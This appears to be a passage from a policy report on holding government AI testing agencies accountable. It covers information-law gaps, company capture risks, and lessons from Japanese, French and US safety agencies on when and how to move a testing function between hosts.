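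People harmed by a faulty model have the least power. Bovens doubts that citizens' panels and interest groups are full accountability forums, because they often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences. Publication can still influence behaviour. British and Dutch inspectors put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens saw little evidence that many parents acted on them, but head teachers felt increasingly obliged to account for themselves in public. An AI testing agency could similarly publish its replies to complaints and set a deadline for each reply.

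### Laws that may not reach a hybrid body

Several of these forums depend on laws written for ordinary government departments. The Congressional Research Service found that the usual tools for holding US agencies accountable, such as the budget and the general management laws, do not apply to most hybrid bodies.

Federally funded research and development centres depend on federal support, but contractors operate and manage them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026). This leaves a gap in accountability, because the Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to "agency records", and a contractor is normally not an agency.

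The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A group of doctors wanted the raw data from a government-funded study of diabetes treatments. The court held that data a private grantee produced, owned and kept were not agency records because no federal agency had obtained copies, even though an agency had relied on the study. In *Gilmore v. US Dept. of Energy* (1998), a federal court in California repeated the rule that a private grantee is not an agency unless the government supervises it almost day to day.

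Whether a contractor's records count as agency records depends mainly on whether the agency controls them, according to Justice Department guidance quoted in Sekera (2017). Suppose a research centre tests a model for the Commerce Department, keeps 10,000 pages of logs and sends the department a 12-page summary. The summary is an agency record, though the department could still withhold parts of it. The public may be unable to obtain the logs unless the contract gives the department control of them. A government that uses such a centre should write ownership of the test data into the contract at the start, when this would be easy, because it could be difficult to negotiate later.

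The Congressional Research Service (2020) names three other federal laws on access to information:

- The Government in the Sunshine Act requires many agencies with a multi-member board to meet in public.
- The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees that advise the government to have balanced membership and, in most cases, open meetings.
- The Privacy Act lets people see many of the records that agencies hold about them.

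A contractor's own board or expert panel will usually be outside the first two, even if it decides which AI models the centre tests first.

Congress sometimes sets accountability rules for particular bodies that general laws don't cover. In 1997 it extended parts of the advisory committee law to the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration. Rules written for a single body can be odd, as in the charter of the National Ski Patrol, which requires an annual report to Congress but forbids Congress to print it for the public.

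Procurement and ethics rules are uneven too. Critics of the research centres object that some receive large contracts without competition. MITRE's *FFRDCs* (2025), a guide from a company that runs several of the centres, states that they must be free of organisational conflicts of interest and generally cannot compete with industry for government work. But an operator with no conflict of its own can still employ scientists who own shares in companies whose products they assess. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in 2008 that some sponsoring agencies had no specific rules on such personal conflicts at their centres. It recommended that agencies share what they had learned about safeguards, and the Defense Department held a forum for this in December 2012.

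Japan avoids part of the problem because a 2001 law on access to information covers all incorporated administrative agencies, including IPA. Anyone can ask IPA for documents, including those of the AI safety institute's secretariat. The law lets an agency withhold information that a company supplied voluntarily on a reasonable condition of secrecy, which could cover most of what an AI developer shares. The agency must still disclose such information where necessary to protect people's lives, health, livelihoods or property.

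Ethics rules are less uniform in Japan. The civil service ethics law does not directly bind IPA's own employees, so their obligations depend largely on IPA's rules. As a result, these employees and the officials on loan who work beside them may have different duties to declare gifts, shares or outside jobs.

A legislature can also create a gap deliberately. When the British parliament founded the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2022 to fund high-risk science, it exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act. Ministers argued that this would spare a small organisation administrative work. An AI testing agency could make the same argument, but its case would be weaker because the public relies on its judgement of other people's products.

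### Answering to several masters

Adding more forums can make an agency less accountable if they want different things. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, separates five meanings of the word. Applied to testers who find that a popular model gives dangerous medical advice, they lead to different actions:

| Meaning | What it requires | What the testers would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
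| Transparency | Reveal the facts | Publish immediately |
| Liability | Face consequences for mistakes | Wait until they are certain |
| Controllability | Do what the political superior wants | Follow the minister's timetable |
| Responsibility | Follow laws and professional rules | Respect the confidentiality agreement |
| Responsiveness | Meet the needs of the people served | Warn hospitals before anyone else |

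Koppell argues that organisations become less effective when people hold them to conflicting meanings of accountability, which he calls "multiple accountabilities disorder". His case is ICANN, the non-profit that manages the internet's domain name system. ICANN drew heavy criticism in its first four years, and Koppell thinks conflicting expectations were one source of its leaders' difficulties. A case study of one organisation over four years can show how the problem arises, but not how common it is.

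The agency's founding rules can settle some conflicts in advance. For example, they could require testers who find an urgent danger to health to warn hospitals first and publish within 30 days, even if a confidentiality clause would otherwise forbid it. The testers would then know what to do, and parliament could judge them by whether they followed the rules.

When an agency has several parent ministries, a different failure can occur, in which no minister is responsible. If Japan's institute failed to test an important model, three bodies could each have a truthful excuse. The Cabinet Office could blame a lack of money, the economy ministry could say that it does not set the testing policy, and IPA could say that it followed the committee's programme.

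Informal reporting lines make an agency harder to hold to account. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described one from the US centre to the White House. If Congress asks why a finding is late, the commerce secretary can refer the question to the White House, which can point out that the centre is part of Commerce.

The simplest remedy is to publish a document naming one minister to answer in parliament for all the testers' work. Other ministries can still request and pay for tests, but their requests should go through that minister or a committee that publishes its decisions. This gives up some of the neutrality expected of a shared agency, but it is still better than letting every ministry influence the testers without making any minister responsible for defending their work.

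### How companies can capture their testers

Companies can capture a testing body through ordinary working relationships, without bribing or threatening anyone. The body needs staff who have built advanced models. Most such people have worked for AI companies, and many will return to the industry. A tester on a two-year contract knows that the company whose model they are testing could be their employer next year.

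Federal ethics law covers the US centre's staff because they are government employees. A criminal statute forbids them to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. A separate rule generally bars new employees from matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency authorises the work. In Britain, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the AI taskforce in 2023, the government announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models. Former British officials may need permission to take certain outside jobs for up to two years after they leave.

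These rules do not automatically cover the staff of a contractor or a separate agency. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics complain of a "revolving door" between government, research centres and the companies that work for them. One former US defence secretary joined the boards of both RAND and the arms manufacturer General Dynamics. He may have acted properly in both roles, but outsiders could reasonably ask whose interests he had in mind when RAND's work affected General Dynamics.

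Secondments are riskier than ordinary hiring because the person expects to return to their company and may still be on its payroll. An agency can use secondees to build testing software, but should keep them away from results about their employer or its direct competitors, since the employer can profit from a harsh report on a rival.

Free computing creates dependence that is harder to notice. Suppose an agency spends $2 million a year on computing and gets another $3 million in credits from two AI companies. If one company withdraws credits worth $1.5 million, the agency loses 30 per cent of its computing capacity. It might hesitate to publish a report that could lead a company to do this. The credits may also let the company see when the testers are busy and which models they use. The agency could avoid most of the problem by paying for all the computing its product tests need and using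 company credits only for general research.

Joint research with companies can also bias the agency's evaluations. A tester who has spent a year writing a paper with a company's scientists may find it hard to call the company's safeguards useless. The agency can assign different people to research and evaluation, although a team of 30 will struggle to keep the two roles separate.

Companies can also retaliate against critical testers by restricting their access. An agency can make this harder to hide by publishing how many days of access each company gave it to each model and whether the safeguards were off. If a company cut the agency's access from 20 days to four after a critical report, readers could judge for themselves whether it was retaliating.

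When White House officials stopped the US centre from publishing its assessments, OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times. The Albanian summary says OpenAI had also asked for more money for the centre. OpenAI may value good tests, and it may also prefer a voluntary tester to security agencies that could delay its products. Its support fits both explanations and is not evidence of capture.

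Too little public evidence exists to establish whether company ties have changed any AI institute's findings. According to Transformer, the pressure on the US centre's reports came from the White House. This is only slightly reassuring, because testers who soften a sentence to keep a company happy leave no public trace. An outside auditor would have to compare the drafts with the final report and ask who requested each change, so agencies should keep their drafts.

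### Do separate agencies weaken democratic control?

Critics of hybrid bodies start from the principle that public officials exist to carry out the laws that elected representatives pass. According to the Congressional Research Service, these critics believe that hybrids tend to serve small groups with a direct interest, while the public carries the risk. If efficiency conflicts with political accountability, they would put accountability first.

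Agencies that gain independence can come under other pressures. The US Social Security Administration left its parent department in 1994. A study cited by the Congressional Research Service found few, if any, of the expected benefits. The agency had escaped the department's policy preferences but was more exposed to the groups it served and to disputes between Congress and the president. AI testers moved out of a ministry could likewise deal less with the minister and more with the AI companies.

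Defenders reply that ministers often have less control over their ministries than they appear to. A minister formally answers for thousands of officials but can follow only a fraction of their work, and routine supervision leaves few public records. A separate agency can have a performance agreement with published objectives, so outsiders can compare its results with those objectives every year. Defenders want to judge managers by their results and let them choose their methods.

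This is a good argument if the agreement measures the right things. In the early 1990s the US Internal Revenue Service improved its performance by collecting more tax, but it apparently treated taxpayers less fairly as a result, and the improvement damaged it politically. AI testers would be similarly tempted to meet a target of 50 evaluations a year by testing 50 small, harmless models.

Coverage, the share of frontier models the agency tests before release, is a better target. If companies release ten frontier models in a year and the agency tests six before release, its coverage is 60 per cent. The minister can ask whether the other four went untested because companies refused access or because the agency was too slow. A second target could be the share of sampled tests that another team managed to repeat. Neither number would show whether the agency had looked for the right dangers, so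 parliament should still question the director in person.

The Congressional Research Service describes this dispute as a conflict of principles and does not test whether performance agreements work. The South Korean study of 44 agencies gives the defenders some support. But an agreement can set weak targets, as the Japanese institute's did by not requiring it to test a frontier model.

The critics are right about the gaps in information and ethics laws, and they have the better case if those gaps remain. But a legislature can close most of them in the agency's founding law. An agency with information and ethics duties and a published agreement would probably be easier to control than a ministry unit that publishes neither its objectives nor its results.

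### An accountability checklist

Officials can use the checklist before a government creates the agency and each year afterward. For each instrument, they should ask to see the document itself, because a description of the procedure does not prove that anyone follows it.

| Instrument | Document that would prove it works | Sign that it has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One responsible minister | Published instruction naming the minister | Two ministries refer the same question to each other |
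| Performance agreement | Objectives, results and the minister's reasons for the grade | The agency meets every target but misses major new models |
| Parliamentary scrutiny | Hearing transcript and written answers, with a secret annex if needed | Members ask the same question for a year without an answer |
| Independent audit | Audit report with the agency's reply and deadlines for changes | Auditors check the spending but never open a test file |
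| Legal duties | Founding law that states what the agency must do and who can sue | Judges reject claims because the law sets no duty |
| Information law | Log of requests with a reason for each refusal | A contractor holds the data and the agency has only a summary |
| Scientific review | Another team's attempt to repeat a test, including any disagreement | Reviewers see only the final report |
| Public complaints | Published replies with dates | The agency acknowledges complaints but changes nothing |
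| Conflict-of-interest rules | Register of shares, past employers, secondments and exclusions from tests | A tester joins a company soon after testing its model, with no entry in the register |
| Limits on company support | List of computing credits, joint projects and days of access | The agency cannot say what it would lose if a company withdrew |

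## Deciding when to move the function

A host that suits a team of AI testers may stop suiting it when parliament creates a regulator or when the parent ministry starts withholding reports. AI institutes are too young to show how moving such a team turns out, but older safety fields offer evidence. Japan and France moved their nuclear experts into the regulator, while the United States moved its accident investigators out of the department that regulated transport.

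### Japan's nuclear experts

Japan opened the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES) in October 2003 to check how nuclear operators inspected their own plants. JNES also carried out inspections, safety analysis and research, according to ATOMICA (2014), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia. It was an incorporated administrative agency, the same legal form as IPA, and had about 400 staff. It supported the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA was part of METI, which promoted nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *More manpower for Japanese regulator* (2014).

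Two official inquiries examined Japan's nuclear regulators after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. The parliamentary inquiry held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. It concluded that the regulators' independence from politicians, operators and the ministries promoting nuclear energy was "a mockery", as quoted in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2012 Annual Report*. It also blamed the regulators' capture on a lack of expertise. The regulators had postponed new rules and let operators apply existing ones voluntarily.

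If an operator says its sea wall is high enough and nobody at the regulator can check the calculation, the regulator has to take the operator's word for it.

The government's own inquiry paid more attention to resources. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, NISA had so few people that domestic paperwork crowded out contact with foreign regulators. Officials knew they should review Japanese standards against international ones, but mostly failed to. The inquiry called for the next regulator to build specialist skills and have a suitable budget and staff.

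NISA was short of expertise even though hundreds of specialists worked for it at JNES. One likely reason is that managers without technical knowledge struggle to ask specialists the right questions or recognise a worrying answer. Before the reform, Morimoto and Sawada argued in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* that improving senior managers' expertise was more urgent than reorganising the regulator. JNES also had its own faults. Documents obtained by the Mainichi Daily News showed that it had copied an inspection manual from a fuel supplier it was supposed to inspect.

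In June 2012, Japan's parliament passed a law creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), partly to end the problems of having one organisation both promote and regulate nuclear energy (translation published by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). The NRA formally belongs to the environment ministry, but its chairman and four commissioners exercise their powers independently and serve five-year terms. The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint them, or to dismiss them for misconduct or incapacity.

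The same law required the government to abolish JNES as soon as possible and move its staff to the NRA. A House of Representatives resolution called the merger indispensable to unified nuclear safety administration.

The experts moved in two stages. By March 2013 JNES answered to the NRA but still employed its own staff. The merger followed on 1 March 2014, 20 months after the original law, and required a second law to dissolve JNES. Under the bill for that law, the state took over JNES's assets and debts, and the NRA had to create a special procedure for hiring JNES employees.

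Most of JNES's staff moved to the NRA, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014). The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY2013 Annual Report* shows that the NRA's workforce grew from 545 to 1,025, including temporary posts for the integration. But The Japan Times' *Bill to bolster NRA moves forward* (2013) reported that many of JNES's staff had previously worked for makers of nuclear plants and that more than half were 50 or older, so many of the experts the NRA gained would soon retire.

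Two years later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of foreign regulators to review the system. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) praised the NRA as independent and transparent. It also found that the NRA still had too few qualified people, that its departments worked in isolation, and that it might struggle to recruit and keep staff. The NRA could not tell how many days it spent on each kind of inspection. The merger may not have caused the staff shortage, since much of it came from reviewing every reactor against new standards, but the merger alone did not give the regulator the expertise it needed.

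It did not settle the question of independence for good either. In *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, Katsuta and Suzuki say the remaining problems include political pressure from a pro-nuclear government and the lack of an independent body to evaluate the NRA. In 2026 the campaign group CNIC complained that the NRA accepted staff seconded from companies it regulates and put them in its licensing department.

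JNES is an uncomfortable precedent for J-AISI because J-AISI sits in an agency under METI. In the 2014 merger, JNES's experts joined an authority that decided whether reactors could restart. Japan could not do the same with J-AISI's testers, because it has no regulator that licenses AI models. They could only move to another office without such powers, and the obvious one, the Cabinet Office, also promotes AI.

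Japan could more easily copy the nuclear law's rule that NRA officials may not transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear energy, apart from exceptional cases in the first five years. J-AISI borrows officials who expect to return to their ministries after a year or two. A similar rule for AI could cover only those who judge products, so that J-AISI could still borrow people to write guides.

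### France's merger of expert and regulator

France reorganized its nuclear safety oversight without an accident forcing it to. It had two bodies, the regulator ASN and the institute IRSN, which supplied most of the technical expertise. A law of 21 May 2024 combined ASN with nearly all of IRSN, and the merged authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025 (ASNR, 2026). ASNR kept the status of an independent administrative authority.

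The law's title gives the government's main reason: to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. More reactor projects would mean more safety reviews, and a single organisation would not have to pass each file to another one and back. At a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, one speaker said the law's basic purpose was to prevent accidents, ahead of merging budgets and administrations. The law could serve both purposes, but when a government presents a reform as help for an industry, people will wonder whether the government wants to improve safety reviews or speed them up.

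*Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, by the trade union federation CGT Équipement, objected that whoever makes a decision should not control the risk assessment that comes before it. Suppose experts think a reactor with a cracked pipe should stay shut, and the regulator wants to let it restart. With two organisations, outsiders can compare the experts' opinion with the decision and ask why they differ. In a merged body, a manager can settle the disagreement before anyone outside hears of it. ASNR, the body created by the merger, could reduce this risk by publishing its experts' opinions separately from its decisions.

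Parliament also resisted the merger. Deputies rejected a first attempt in March 2023 and complained of the government's "unpreparedness", according to a headline cited in the encyclopedia entry *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection*. When the government tried again, a committee of the Assemblée nationale deleted the article creating ASNR from the bill, but parliament restored the merger before passing the law.

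The early assessments come mainly from ASNR itself. In its report on 2025, ASNR describes heavy set-up work on finance, law, computing and staffing, says it kept both predecessors' work going, and expects further changes in 2026. It declared itself fully operational on 1 March 2026. This is some evidence that a large merger need not stop the work, but it doesn't settle the union's objection. To test that, someone would have to compare the experts' opinions from before and after the merger and check whether the experts disagreed with the regulator less often afterwards.

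Any country that sets up an AI regulator alongside an existing institute will probably face a dispute like the French one. British MPs have already proposed such a regulator, and their plan would keep the UK institute separate, as France once kept IRSN. The comparison is weaker on access, because a nuclear operator needs the regulator's approval whether or not it likes the experts, while most AI companies can still refuse a test.

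### America's accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) moved in the opposite direction. It began in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of aircraft and airlines. The law called the board independent, but its money and administrative support came through the department, according to Lush and Hinton's *National Transportation Safety Board*.

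The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. It was originally funded through the Department of Transportation, whose own regulators could make mistakes that helped cause a crash. If a cargo door opened in flight and the FAA had approved its design, investigators would have to criticise an agency of the department that funded them. Congress concluded that nobody could do this work properly without being "totally separate and independent" from other agencies, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. A 1974 law cut the board's ties to the department, effective April 1975.

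The Department of Transportation could no longer restrict the National Transportation Safety Board's budget or office support after an unwelcome report. The board was still not independent of the president, who nominates its five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation (NTSB). It also gained no power to make the FAA act on a recommendation.

For AI, the board is the best model for incident analysis, because an honest account of an incident will sometimes criticise a ministry.

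The board is a poorer guide for testing AI models before release. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, so it does not need an airline's consent. AI testers usually need the company's consent, and some of the British testers' influence comes from being close to the prime minister. A government could move incident analysis to a separate board and leave evaluation where it is, although a team of 30 may be too small to divide.

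The 1974 law would also be the wrong remedy for the US centre's troubles in 2026. The order to stop publishing came from White House officials, so moving the centre out of the Commerce Department would not by itself have prevented it.

### Triggers for a review

Japan and France moved their experts towards the authority that used most of their work, and Congress moved its investigators away from a department they might have to criticise. A government reviewing its AI testers therefore has to consider both who uses their findings and whom the findings could embarrass.

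The government should agree in advance on what will start a review, because the ministry that would lose the testers is unlikely to suggest one. The thresholds in the table are starting points, and a government could reasonably choose others.

| Trigger | When to start the review | Likely destination | Main cost of moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New enforcement powers | When parliament passes the law, before the regulator opens | The regulator, or a separate body with a legal duty to advise it | Companies may stop volunteering early versions of models |
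| Repeated suppression of findings | Ministers withhold two reports beyond the agreed deadline within a year | A body that answers to parliament | Less contact with ministers and officials |
| Failure to recruit | A third of the funded technical posts stay empty for a year | A research institute or an agency with freer pay rules | Some of the remaining testers leave |
| Loss of model access | A leading developer withholds two major models in a row | A regulator that can demand models, or one working with the testers | Possible court cases, and months without tests |
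| Parent ministry gains a stake in a product | Before the ministry funds or buys a model that the testers may judge | Another parent ministry, perhaps with the same host | New objectives and a transfer of budget |

**New enforcement powers** call for an early decision on whether to merge the existing testing team into the new regulator, since the two will otherwise compete for the same few experts. The decision depends largely on how much of the team's work would serve the regulator. A merger makes sense if, for example, 40 of the team's 50 evaluations each year would support the regulator's cases. If only ten would, the regulator could commission those and leave the team outside, where companies may speak more freely.

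**Suppression** of reports should lead to a move only after the review has established who held them back. If it was the parent ministry, moving the function to a body outside the ministry would help. If it was the head of government's office, the testers need legal protection against that office wherever they are placed. A duty to publish may solve the problem without a move and would take less time to introduce.

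Recruitment can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the host. The reviewers should ask people who turned down a job why. If seven out of ten name the salary and the ministry's pay scale prevents a better offer, a different host could help. If they name a shortage of computing power, a new host with the same budget would not help. Even a research institute can struggle to find testers, as South Korea's has.

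**Loss of access** is the trigger most likely to lead to a useless move. A new parent agency may help if a company fears that the industry ministry will show its secrets to a domestic rival. It won't help if the company objects to any outside test, because that company will accept one only if the law requires it. Moving the UK institute would not have helped in 2026 either, when the White House asked developers to withhold models from it.

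**A stake in a product** is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong yet. METI's planned robot model would meet this trigger for J-AISI. The review could recommend moving the testers under a different parent ministry while keeping their employer, offices and computers the same, as happened with JNES in its first stage under the NRA.

Governments should also review the arrangement on a fixed date, since a slow decline may never cross a threshold. Japan's 2012 law required the government to carry out a review within three years and to consider placing the regulator under the Cabinet Office. France set a much shorter timetable. According to a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, ASNR owed the parliamentary science office two reports by 1 July 2025, one on its future resources and one on how the reform had gone. A broken payroll system would show up within six months, but it takes longer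 to learn whether experts have become more cautious. For AI testers, a progress report after six months and a full review after two or three years would cover both.

### What a move costs

Losing staff is usually the biggest drawback of moving the function. Suppose a team of 40 testers changes host and ten leave. Each replacement takes nine months to hire and three to train, so the team loses ten person-years of work. The 30 who stay spend a tenth of their first year on new contracts, computers and security checks, which uses up another three person-years. In total, the team loses 13 person-years, or about a third of its annual output.

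If the new host makes all 40 testers 10 per cent more productive, the team gains four person-years a year and needs more than three years to recover the loss. If only four people leave, the loss falls to 7.6 person-years and the team recovers it in about two years. A government that moves testers to protect their independence may accept the larger loss, but one that hopes for better productivity should work hard to keep people.

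Japan tried to keep staff through pay. The parliamentary resolution asked the government to maintain JNES employees' pay and take account of their qualifications, and the bill provided special allowances for some staff. France's new authority was to combine 1,600 IRSN employees with 500 civil servants from ASN, so people doing similar work could have different contracts, pensions and prospects. AI testers can leave more easily than most nuclear inspectors because AI companies want the same skills. The new host should therefore give each tester a written offer before the government announces the date of the move.

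Access agreements with companies are harder to move than staff contracts. A law can transfer an agency's legal obligations to its successor, as the Japanese law did, but it cannot make a company lend the successor its next model. The company may want to know who can now read its secrets, whether a regulator works nearby, and whether the new computers are secure. Access agreements should specify from the start what happens if the host changes. A useful clause would keep the existing terms in force for 12 months while the company and the new host negotiate.

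Moving the laboratory will interrupt some tests whenever it happens, because AI companies release models all year. The old laboratory should keep running until the new one has repeated some of its results. If the same model completes 70 of 100 tasks in the old laboratory and 45 in the new one, the set-up has changed, and the testers need to find out how before they report on anything else.

Some tasks may not belong in the new host. France transferred IRSN's passive dosimetry, which uses badges to measure workers' radiation exposure, to its atomic energy commission, the CEA. If a regulator absorbed J-AISI's testers, IPA could keep the guides and tools for companies.
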